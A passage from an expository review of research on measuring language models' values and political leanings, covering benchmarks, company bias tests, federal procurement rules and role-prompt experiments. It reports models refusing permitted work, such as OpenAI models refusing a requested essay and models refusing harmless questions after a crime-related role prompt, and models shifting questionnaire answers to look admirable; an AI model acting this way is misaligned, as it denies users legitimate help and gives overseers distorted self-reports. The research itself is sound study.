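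### The same conflicts for twelve models

A researcher can avoid this problem by sending every model the same requests. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that reported "value crystallization", did this with five Anthropic models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values from Huang and colleagues' list and had three models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user about to face a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that cloud computing will cut IT costs by 50%. The three models also wrote versions in which the user already leans towards one of the values, for a total of more than 410,000 requests.

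For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies, from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). An automatic procedure then matched each model's reply to a point on the scale. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores, using the higher of the results for the two values. For example, if six models score 1 and six score 5, the standard deviation is 2. They kept requests with a standard deviation of at least 1.5 and removed near-duplicates, which left 43,960 requests.

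On these requests, Claude models more often expressed "ethical responsibility" and "intellectual integrity", OpenAI's models "efficiency and resource optimization", and Gemini and Grok "emotional depth". Other values varied between models without clearly dividing by company. For example, some models expressed "business effectiveness" 4.5 times as often as others.

The method exaggerates the differences. Claude 4 Opus listed only the values that set a reply apart from the other eleven, so a value that all twelve models put first would never appear in the counts. The researchers also counted values only for requests that had already divided the models, and only about 70,000 of the 300,000 distinct requests divided them widely. The results show how the models differ on requests that divide them, and for Google and xAI they describe one model each.

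Tim, a researcher who posted an interim reanalysis on the Alignment Forum, tested whether each model's choices in these data follow a ranking of values. He treated each request as a contest between two values and gave every value a strength θ, so that

P(value 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − θ₂))),

with an adjustment for requests that favour one side. Grok 4's strengths were 3.69 for "dramatic craft" and −3.41 for "narrative restraint", so on an unslanted request it should favour dramatic craft 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini the strengths were 1.71 and −0.02, which gives 85%.

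The rankings predicted 88.1% of held-out contests for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would get 50%. A single ranking describes some models much better than others. Some contests are easy to predict because the list of values includes "ethical negligence" and "moral disregard", which Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the bottom.

The rankings also did better than chance in longer conversations on 20 pairs of values. But when Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values, the model was generally no more likely to comply. Refusals seem to depend largely on something other than the priorities that the ranking captures.

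### Long answers, writing requests and role-play

Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that models show in short reactions with those in long answers. They tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2 7B and OLMo 7B, and varied the number of arguments in the long answers. Short and long answers correlated only weakly. Long answers with different numbers of arguments also correlated only weakly with each other, so the gap between short and long answers can't be due simply to short tests missing something about ordinary use. These small models may have few settled preferences, or the scoring may have been noisy. The earlier version of the paper (2025) acknowledges that the model used to label the values may have labelled some of them wrongly.

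The best-grounded prompts for measuring political stances come from real users. In *IssueBench* (2025), Röttger and colleagues took 3,916 templates for writing requests and 212 political issues from five collections of real conversations. They phrased each issue in three ways and combined every phrasing with every template to make 2,490,576 prompts, which they used to test eight models. A stance that appears across thousands of ordinary requests can't be an artefact of one wording, a problem that weakened the Political Compass results. Röttger and colleagues define an issue bias as a consistent tendency to express one stance on an issue, whether for, against or neutral, and they don't assume that every bias is bad.

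*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) instead puts models under pressure in 20 four-stage role-plays on subjects such as unions and sanctuary cities. The model first describes its thoughts and feelings, then weighs conflicting loyalties, then names its "non-negotiables" before a deadline, and finally explains what it sacrificed. Three other models score each reply on five liberal and five conservative traits, and a formula combines the scores into a total from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

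Seven of the eight models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average is indistinguishable from zero. Models scored higher on commitment in the role-plays than when asked directly, averaging 4.47 and 3.08 respectively on a five-point scale. This is to be expected, since a model that follows the instruction to name its non-negotiables has to commit to something. Paraphrasing also changed the trait scores more in the later stages, but the political totals shifted by only 0.6 points on average between the first stage and the last.

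Zero on this scale doesn't mean neutral, however. When the judges scored a deliberately balanced answer as a check, they gave it +15.5. Relative to that score, the seven models lean left by 9 to 23 points, and Grok leans right by 23. A single balanced answer is a weak reference point, but it is enough to show that the raw totals overstate the left lean.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

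In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each: one neutral, two that lean gently left or right, and two with emotionally charged language. GPT-5 thinking scores each reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
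- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI gives worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity don't score zero, so a model's score is better compared with theirs than with zero. The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but most replies have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred did, the estimate would allow bias in up to 1% of the political ones.

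Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Some of this difference may come from how provocative each question is, because the liberal and conservative questions in OpenAI's examples aren't exact counterparts. On immigration, the liberal question asks why "we" fund "racist border militarization" while children die, and the conservative one asks why the military doesn't make the border safer.

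Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of matched requests. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as an essay defending Democratic or Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views |
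|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The ranking depends on the criterion. Llama 4 came last on even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views more often than Gemini, which came first. Acknowledging opposing views may not be a virtue when the user has asked for a persuasive essay. The comparison between companies is also uneven, because the Claude models, Grok and Llama were tested with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini were tested without theirs. Anthropic reports that a system prompt can appreciably change the result.

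In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. With so many models scoring around 95%, the test can now do little to distinguish between good ones. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's published report on that model's testing, also has a section on even-handedness.

### Several meanings of neutral

Neutrality can also depend on the audience. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. According to Khetan and Khetan, the study surveyed more than 10,000 Americans and found such a slant in nearly all of 24 models. Gemini and Grok scored above 95% on Anthropic's test in the same year, but both results can be correct.

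| Source | What a neutral model does |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Avoids all five faults, whichever way the question leans |
| Anthropic | Helps both sides equally well |
| Khetan and Khetan | Shows liberal and conservative traits in equal measure |
| Harrison | Gives answers in which readers see no slant |

Suppose a model always gives a balanced overview of abortion. It should do well on OpenAI's test, but it might lose marks on Anthropic's for not writing a persuasive essay when someone asked for one. It also has an issue bias as *IssueBench* defines the term, because it consistently expresses a neutral stance.

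Questions with a strong scientific answer are harder still to score. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. They count this as a breach of OpenAI's published rules, under which models should present views from any point on the spectrum. The refusal would lower a model's score on a test of equal help if the model wrote the opposite essay, but it might raise the score on a test of accuracy.

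### What US agencies require

The US government has made neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. An executive order of July 2025 set out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo by the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, told agencies how to apply them. It defines neutral models as nonpartisan tools that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Under the memo, developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

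The memo requires an agency to ask the seller for a policy on acceptable use, a summary document such as a system card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. The agency may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. The memo sets no test or passing score, so compliance depends mainly on documents. It doesn't cover national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

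Individual agencies can go further. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause that requires sellers to test for ideological bias, with prompt pairs "where feasible", and to check every year that the system still complies. If a seller doesn't fix a breach, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. The clause doesn't yet apply to contracts for managing and operating the department's sites.

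The two documents also define neutrality differently. The memo's rule covers what developers do intentionally, whereas the Department of Energy requires that a system "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. A model that leans left only because of its training text could satisfy the memo's rule but break the department's. Taken literally, "any viewpoint" also covers the view that vaccines do more harm than good, which a truth-seeking model ought to disfavour. The clause gives no threshold for "systematically", so a seller could report a score of 66% or 96% without knowing whether its model passes.

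### How far to trust a model as scorer

Almost every number above depends on a model's judgment. One check is whether different scorers agree, but raw agreement can mislead, because two scorers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether 5,000 replies complied with OpenAI's published rules. On average, two judges agreed on 72% of replies. Given how often each found fault, they would have agreed on about 52% by chance, so agreement was only moderate (κ = 0.42). Many disagreements were about what the rules mean. For example, one model wrote a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. o3 accepted it because nothing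 in it was false, but Claude objected that leaving out established science made it inaccurate.

In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same grade for even-handedness 92% of the time. If each passed 90% of the pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance, and κ would be about 0.56. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than people, but two models can agree on a wrong grade.

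There is less evidence from direct checks against people. Huang and colleagues had six reviewers look at 80 conversations, and the reviewers accepted the scorer's list of Claude's values in 79 of them (98.8%). The researchers asked reviewers to think of the values they would have named and then judge whether the scorer's list covered them well. This standard is lenient because a reviewer could accept several quite different lists for the same conversation. The researchers didn't measure whether reviewers agreed with one another.

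A scorer's own politics could also distort the results. To guard against this, Khetan and Khetan chose three judges with different leanings: Grok 4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1 mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between. The judges agreed closely, with κ between 0.84 and 0.91, but all three placed the balanced answer to the left of zero. The list of traits may explain this, because it includes "nuanced pragmatism", apparently as a liberal trait, and "moral certainty", apparently as a conservative one. If so, an answer is scored as more liberal for weighing both sides, and choosing different judges would not remove the error.

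Claude shows little sign of favouring itself as a grader, since it rated Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 and Claude differed most when grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one was polite and neutral but said little more than that the issue was complex. Claude failed such pairs because the other reply made a real argument. Both graders had the same written criteria, so part of Llama 4's low score reflects how Claude interprets "even-handed".

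## Experiments that change the role, the audience or the conversation

Suppose a model with no assigned role ranks honesty above loyalty, but puts loyalty to a client first after a researcher adds "You are a defence lawyer" to the system prompt. The model's values may be unstable, or it may be accurately predicting what a defence lawyer would say. If it is predicting, the second answer shows what the model has learned about lawyers rather than its own priorities, and the first might likewise show only what it has learned about AI assistants.

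Two main accounts describe whose values such answers express. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that language models role-play. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) summarises the idea as a model always playing some character that suits the context. The helpful assistant is then one of many characters. The other account gives more weight to post-training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues describe a 2026 version, in which a model learns many characters from its training text and post-training selects and refines one of them, which becomes the default.

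Under both accounts, a model can play a pirate, but they differ on how much of the default assistant remains in the pirate's answers. If the model only ever plays roles, a new role should change every answer it is relevant to, and the model should have no tendency to return to a default. If the model has a default character with stable dispositions, traces of that character should remain in its answers when it plays other roles, and it may reject some roles or slip out of them.

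### Making a good impression

People adjust their answers to look better when they think someone is judging them. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* lists politics and religion among the subjects where this is a particular problem, and values questionnaires contain many questions about both.

Salecha and colleagues found a similar effect in language models in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024). Their Big Five questionnaire scored personality on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). The more questions they put into one prompt, the further GPT-4's scores moved towards the more admired end of each scale. Five questions were enough for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to recognise a personality survey more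 than 90% of the time. When the researchers told the models what the survey was, a single question was enough to shift their scores. These models are now outdated, but the result is still a reason to send each item in a separate call. Separate calls can still reveal the purpose, as in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' study, where each call began with instructions written for survey participants.

Newer models also describe themselves in flattering terms. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 on conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 for people, and 2.11 on neuroticism, compared with 3.04. But it scored 3.10 on extraversion, slightly below people's 3.18. Psychologists generally count extraversion as desirable too, so a general tendency to give admirable answers should have raised that score. The profile seems to fit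 the role of an assistant, which has to be careful and calm but needn't be outgoing. The scores aren't enough to tell whether GPT-5's answers overstate its good qualities or describe its usual behaviour correctly.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far models can shift their scores on purpose. In December 2025 they tested three sizes of GPT-5, three of Gemini 2.5, and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. They invented 50 personas with known positions on the Big Five and described each in words, using "extremely", "very" or "a bit" to mark the strength of a trait. Each model answered as each persona under two instructions, one to be as honest as possible and one to give a really good impression. For each trait, the researchers calculated

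d = average change in score / standard deviation of the changes,

and reversed the sign for neuroticism, so that a positive d always means a move towards the desirable end.

When the models rated 60 statements one at a time, d was positive and statistically significant for all 45 combinations of model and trait. Okada and colleagues describe the shifts as comparable to those of people instructed to fake their answers.

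A small shift can still produce a large d if it is nearly the same for every persona. For example, in two invented models, the average persona gains 0.3 points of agreeableness. If the gains have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first model and 0.6 in the second, d is 3 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. For each pair, the model picks the statement that describes it better and rates how much better. The two statements concern different traits but are about equally desirable, so a persona that is trying to impress gains nothing by choosing either. For example, one pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and another is "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the statements' desirability. On a sample of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

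With the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. The other 41 aren't necessarily zero, because with 50 personas and a correction for multiple tests, a shift has to reach a d of about 0.5 to count as significant, though Okada and colleagues advise caution above 0.2. The pairs still measured personality. For most models, the estimated profiles correlated at 0.5 or more with the profiles the researchers had assigned. Single ratings often correlated more strongly, but they also supplied twice as many answers.

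These results apply to values only by analogy, because the experiment tested personality. The models were also told to fake, so the experiment shows that single ratings are easy to fake, not that models fake them unasked. Matching statements for desirability may not work as well for values either. A person can do chores right away without finding that admirable, but whether someone puts honesty above loyalty is nearly the same question as which of the two they find more admirable. Matching value statements for desirability could therefore remove part of what the test is meant to measure. Using people's desirability ratings instead of the model's would help only where the two differ.

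### Telling the model about other participants

Li and colleagues kept the task the same but told their nine models that other participants would see the answers and might rely on them when forming opinions. This had little effect on the four worldview scores. A few averages changed detectably, but in no consistent direction. Perhaps the announcement adds little because a model that has to rate a statement about authority from 1 to 5 already treats the task as a survey.

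Feedback had more effect. The researchers told the models that none, one or four of five other participants had agreed with their stance, and report that six of the nine models then shifted significantly on all four worldviews. The correct count may be five, because the paper includes GPT-4o in the six but also reports no significant effect on its fatalism score.

As the reported agreement increased, most models endorsed egalitarianism and individualism more strongly. Li and colleagues conclude that support from others strengthens the values a model already favours. But as more participants agreed with their stance, Llama 3.3 70B and GLM-4-9B moved towards neutral on fatalism, whereas this explanation predicts that they would reject it more firmly. The score went up in all of these cases, so a prompt that reports a lot of agreement may just make a model readier to agree with the next statement,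 regardless of its content. Researchers could test this by centring the scores, as they do with Schwartz questionnaires.

### Giving the model a role

Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave their eight models one-sentence system prompts, such as "You are a philosopher", and repeated both of their surveys.

| Role | Primals Inventory | Longer worldview survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | No effect | Few positions moved |
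| Philosopher | No effect | Few positions moved, mainly towards a spiritual view of reality |
| Tax accountant | Small shifts | More moved, including towards hierarchical authority |
| Tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes | Small shifts: the world is less good and less safe, but more alive | Most moved, especially on moral and social questions |

The researchers suggest that beliefs about whether the world is good or safe behave like stable dispositions, while positions on the longer survey depend more on the role. They may be right, but the two surveys also use different formats. A slight change in leaning has little effect on an average of ratings on the inventory, but it can reverse a choice between positions on the longer survey. The role may also be more relevant to the longer survey's questions, since a tax accountant's work has more to do with authority than with whether life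 holds more beauty than ugliness. Separating these explanations would require asking about both sets of beliefs in the same format.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to play the tax-evading accountant in all 173 recorded attempts, on the grounds that it was not such an accountant and that tax evasion is illegal. It answered the same items in the other three roles. This supports the default-character account, at least for Claude, unless the refusal came from a narrow rule about crime.

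The other seven models accepted the role, but some of them acted out of character. The researchers also asked the models dangerous science questions, along with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Among the models that had room to become more cautious, the tax-evader prompt sharply increased refusals of both kinds of question. The mention of a crime seems to have made these models more cautious. That is hard to explain if they were simply playing the part, because a character who breaks the law for clients should be more willing to help than usual.

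In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle and colleagues tested roles on a much larger scale. They had seven open models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach and a historian from Ankara. Most personas landed in the left-libertarian quadrant, where the models' answers also tend to fall without a role. When the researchers added the label "right-authoritarian" to the descriptions, every model's answers moved in that direction. Llama 3.1 70B's moved by 4.67 points on the economic axis and 7.18 on the social axis.

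The label "left-libertarian" worked less well. It moved three of the four small models to the economic right, including Qwen2.5 7B by 2.83 points, possibly because they associated "libertarian" with free markets.

In both families that the researchers tested at two sizes, the larger model moved further to the authoritarian right. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared eight models and six kinds of prompt, including personas and persuasion, and also found that prompts changed the value rankings of larger models more easily. This doesn't show that larger models have weaker values. Playing a part is a skill, and an actor who can play many parts convincingly is no less principled than one who can't. In Bernardelle and colleagues' tests, the larger models were generally steadier than the small ones when the answer options changed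 order, but not when the researchers reworded the prompt.

### Whether a role survives a change of subject

If models simply play characters, they should play them consistently. Kovač and colleagues tested this on 21 models, all now out of date. They told the models to play 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real-world personas. Each model first had a short conversation with a copy of itself, which acted as the user, about grammar, chess, history, a joke or a poem. It then answered a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire in character.

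*Rank-order stability* is the correlation between the characters' order on a value after one conversation topic and their order after another. It is 1 if the order never changes, so that if Gandalf scores above Saruman on benevolence after a chat about chess, he still does after a joke. It is about 0 if the first order doesn't help predict the second. The researchers averaged it over the ten values and all pairs of topics.

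The most stable model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, had a correlation of 0.43 with the Tolkien characters and 0.50 with the real-world personas. The two versions of GPT-3.5 had correlations of 0.15 and 0.20 with the Tolkien characters. For comparison, a study that followed people from age 20 to 28 found a correlation of 0.66. So the order of the characters changed more when the topic went from chess to a joke than the order of real people did over eight years of early adulthood. Random variation in the sampled answers also lowers these correlations, so the topic doesn't account for all of the change.

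Kovač and colleagues also ran the test without a role. They measured how stable the order of the ten values was within a single respondent, which psychologists call *ipsative stability*. Mixtral scored 0.84, and every post-trained model was more stable than its base version. Post-training therefore appears to make a model's priorities more stable when it has no assigned role.

When the researchers extended Mixtral's conversations from 3 messages to 43, the rank-order stability of the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15, but each character's own ordering of the ten values remained as stable as before. The characters had become more alike, so that Gandalf and Saruman, for example, would end up with similar priorities. Noisier answers alone should have lowered both measures. The researchers suspect that post-training for assistant-like behaviour causes this drift. The default-character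 account predicts the same drift, provided the characters converge on the priorities the model has when it is given no role.

Some older results fit the role-play account better. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), changing only the format of the text around the questions could reduce the correlation between a model's value priorities before and after the change to 0.05. In the human studies used for comparison, which covered adolescence and war, the lowest correlation was 0.59. By contrast, *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when models were given randomly generated demographic profiles, single answers varied with the profile but the overall pattern of answers stayed much the same. However, a demographic profile is a weaker cue than "You are Gandalf", and averaging over many profiles hides the effect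 of each one.

### After a long conversation

People rarely ask a model about its outlook in the first message, so it matters whether earlier conversation changes the answer. Lopez-Sola and colleagues let two copies of each of six models talk freely for 60 messages, then added the survey questions at the end of the conversation.

The conversations drifted to very different topics. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended up exchanging lines about gratitude and silence, a pattern Anthropic had earlier named the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B showed the same pattern. In one conversation, copies of Grok 4.3 came to focus on the court timetable of a lawsuit about floods.

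Afterwards, scores on all four scales of the Primals Inventory rose towards the human average. On the longer survey, the models more often chose the positions that truth and morality are relative and that nature is conscious, and less often chose mechanistic explanations of the world.

The role-play account easily explains the higher scores, because after 60 messages of wonder, agreeing that the world is full of beauty is the natural way to continue the text. But the models' ranking on the inventory stayed largely the same, so whatever made one model's outlook brighter than another's persisted through the conversation. Each dialogue began with instructions telling the models they were free to explore anything. These instructions also raised the scores on their own, though by less.

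The shifts on the longer survey call for more caution because they rest on only six conversations. The researchers gave that survey after one dialogue per model, but gave the inventory after five. It is also unclear whether the spiritual turn itself matters, because the dialogues that turned spiritual came largely from different models than those that didn't.

The changes last only while the dialogue stays in the prompt, and a new conversation with the same model starts from the old scores. If these are changes of belief, they fit Chalmers's proposal to attribute beliefs to an entity tied to one conversation rather than to the trained model.

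In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024) had a model rate its agreement with a statement from −10 to 10, read a four-turn debate between two other copies of itself, one arguing for the statement and one against, and then rate the statement again. Most of the statements came from the Political Compass Test, and the models included GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and several from Mistral and Qwen.

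The average shift was between 0.28 and 8.82 points, depending on the model and the language. In 13 of the 14 combinations it was larger than the shift from paraphrasing the question. Rennard and colleagues also rigged some debates by telling the speaker who shared the model's opinion to argue badly and stammer. In nine of the 14 combinations, the rigged debates moved the ratings further than the fair ones did.

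The researchers treat a small shift as a sign of an entrenched bias, and they found the smallest shifts in the Qwen models. But a shift may also be small because the model repeats the same number regardless of the debate. And a large shift can be a reasonable response to a good argument. In the rigged debates, a model that changes its rating because one speaker stammers is responding to the delivery rather than the argument, so these debates are more informative than the fair ones.

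Rennard and colleagues had 20 people read debates written by GPT-4 and rate 16 of the statements before and after. People mostly kept their opinions, and none changed their views on abortion at all. They were easier to persuade on misinformation and on nonsense statements, where they had no prior convictions. Some of this consistency may be socially desirable responding, because a person who gives two ratings a few minutes apart may not want to look fickle. A model that rates the statement in two separate conversations can't match its second rating to the first, because it has no access to the earlier conversation.

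### Before and after post-training

Post-training changes the model itself, unlike a system prompt or a conversation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the Primals Inventory to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The base model scored within one standard deviation of the human average on Good, Safe and Alive, and just below that range on Enticing. The post-trained model scored significantly lower than the base model on Good, Safe and Alive, and fell below the range on all three. Enticing didn't change significantly.

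The researchers suggest that training a model to anticipate harm in users' requests may teach it that the world is dangerous. This is plausible, but the base model's human-like scores are weaker evidence than they look. Random answers on this six-step scale average 2.5, which is inside the human range for Safe and Alive, about a tenth of a point below it for Good, and further below it for Enticing. The base model's results follow nearly the same pattern. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models often answer surveys almost at random. Llama's base model also varied more from run to run than the post-trained version did. Its answers probably reflected the content to some extent, since a purely random model would have missed the human range on Good as well. Still, post-training may have given Llama a gloomy outlook where it had hardly any before, rather than turning a cheerful model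 gloomy.

The comparison has other limits. The base model can't use the chat format, so it received each item as a plain transcript between a user and an assistant, and this change could account for some of the difference. Comparing one pair of models also can't show which part of post-training matters. Claude Opus 5's near-human scores show that post-training doesn't have to make a model bleak.

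### Refusing to take sides

Post-training also teaches many models to avoid opinions on contested subjects. GPT-4's non-answers on the Political Compass Test and GPT-4o's neutral midpoints between countries may be examples. Different researchers might record such answers as missing data or as moderate views.

A refusal to take sides could come from a value, such as respect for people's freedom to make up their own minds. It should then extend to cases that no company would list as sensitive topics, like a user who asks whether to leave the church she grew up in. It should also sometimes give way to another value, for example if she is in danger. If the model has only learned a rule, it should stay neutral on the topics covered in training and offer opinions freely on the rest. If the neutrality is an artefact, it should depend on which answer options the model is given. GPT-4o's neutrality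 between countries did disappear when the midpoint was removed, but that doesn't prove it was an artefact, because a person who sincerely wanted to stay neutral would also have to choose a side if the form had no neutral option.

In fresh conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions of the worldview survey. With its own 60-message dialogue in the prompt, it declined all 42, on the grounds that the conversation had shown how little it could be certain of. The topics and answer options were the same both times, so neither a rule about topics nor the answer format can explain the difference. Haiku's reason sounds like a commitment to intellectual honesty. If so, the commitment affected its answers only after a conversation had brought it up, much as Zaller and Feldman's respondents answered from whichever considerations came to mind.

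Some evidence also suggests that training models to refuse dangerous requests affects their answers to other questions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues cite an experiment in which Junsol Kim and colleagues (2026) suppressed the internal signal for refusal that small Llama and Gemma models had learned in safety training. The models' answers on belief surveys moved closer to people's. If the training had affected only responses to dangerous requests, suppressing the signal shouldn't have changed these answers.

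A company's intentions don't show whether its model has learned a value or a rule. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company argues that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter. A model trained on this document might stay neutral about abortion out of regard for human agency, or because it has learned to give a balanced reply whenever the word "abortion" appears. Either way, the neutrality would belong to the model in the functional sense, just as a woman's honesty is her own even if her parents taught it to her. But only in the first case could we expect the model to show the same restraint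 on a question its training never covered.

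## Comparing several measures of the same model

Ratings, choices and free text each have their own weaknesses, so the strongest test available is to give one model the same situations in several formats. If its ratings, choices, written advice and conduct all reflect one disposition, they should agree, and a weakness in any one format could not easily explain that agreement. Because the situations are the same in every format, they can't explain any disagreement.

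Conduct is the hardest of the four to include. In the studies below, an "action" is a choice between written options, with no consequences.

### Four tasks on the same 5,144 situations

Chetvergov and colleagues designed *STONIC* for this comparison. They took 5,144 situations from four existing collections, the largest of which holds 3,000 of the AI dilemmas behind Chiu and colleagues' value rankings. The others cover everyday dilemmas, short moral choices, and 104 longer social situations like the divorce case. Each of those 104 comes with five ready-made responses, and every other situation comes with two. The models had four tasks:

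- rate each response separately, on six steps from "not like me at all" to "very much like me"
- choose between the responses in pairs, in both orders
- write an answer without seeing any responses
- choose between that answer and each ready-made response, in both orders

The researchers tested 35 configurations, each an open-weight model with fixed settings. Twenty used post-trained models and 15 used base models. The largest model has 35 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading closed models.

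### Ratings and choices

For each pair of responses, a configuration scored 1 if it chose the response it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the lower-rated one, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. The researchers averaged these scores, giving each collection equal weight, and subtracted 0.5. A result of 0 means the ratings don't help predict the choices.

Seventeen configurations gave enough usable answers for this calculation, and all of them scored above 0 in every collection. The ten that also met the conditions set in advance had a median score of 0.228. A typical one of these ten chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, counting each tie as half. Qwen3.6 27B had the highest rate, at 86%.

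The real link between ratings and choices may be stronger, because tied ratings move the figure towards 50%. Suppose a model gives both responses the same rating in 40% of pairs and chooses the higher-rated response in 88% of the rest. Its score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.728, about the same as the median.

This is good evidence that something in these models carries over from one format to the other. The two formats could still share some weaknesses, since a model that simply favors careful wording would rate a well-written response highly and then choose it.

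### Missing answers

The other 18 configurations, including the 14 base models with almost no usable ratings, gave too few usable answers in at least one of the two tasks. Chetvergov and colleagues treat these format failures as missing answers, not as disagreement. Suppose a model gives usable answers on 60 of 100 pairs and chooses the higher-rated response in 45 of them. It followed its ratings in 75% of the usable pairs. Counting the 40 missing pairs as disagreements would lower this to 45%, and the model would seem to choose against its own ratings.

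Leaving out missing answers can also distort the result, because a model may fail to answer the hardest conflicts and the result would then depend on the easy ones. The researchers therefore counted a result as supported only if every collection had at least 80% usable answers.

GLM-4.7-Flash, the model in the divorce example, illustrates the rule. Its ratings predicted its choices fairly well across the four collections (0.185), but only 53% of its choices were usable, so it isn't among the ten. Averaging its ratings, choices and free answers would give a profile that matches none of them, because its leading values changed with the task: stimulation and benevolence in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its free answers.

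### Do the value profiles match?

To compare such profiles across models, the researchers used a scorer to estimate which Schwartz values each text supports or opposes. They then ranked the ten values for each configuration and task.

| Tasks compared | Median rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
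| Choices and free answers | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

The first figure, 0.73, largely repeats the finding that ratings predict choices. Both profiles combine the scorer's labels for the ready-made responses. The rating profile weights the labels by the model's ratings, and the choice profile combines them according to which response won. When a situation has only two responses and the model chooses the one it rated higher, the two profiles must point in the same direction.

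Free answers are new text that the scorer has to label separately, so part of the drop to 0.43 and 0.50 may come from the scorer. These correlations are also weak evidence for any one model, because two random rankings of ten values reach 0.43 about one time in ten. All 23 configurations with the necessary data had a positive correlation between choices and free answers, which is stronger evidence, though many of these models are related.

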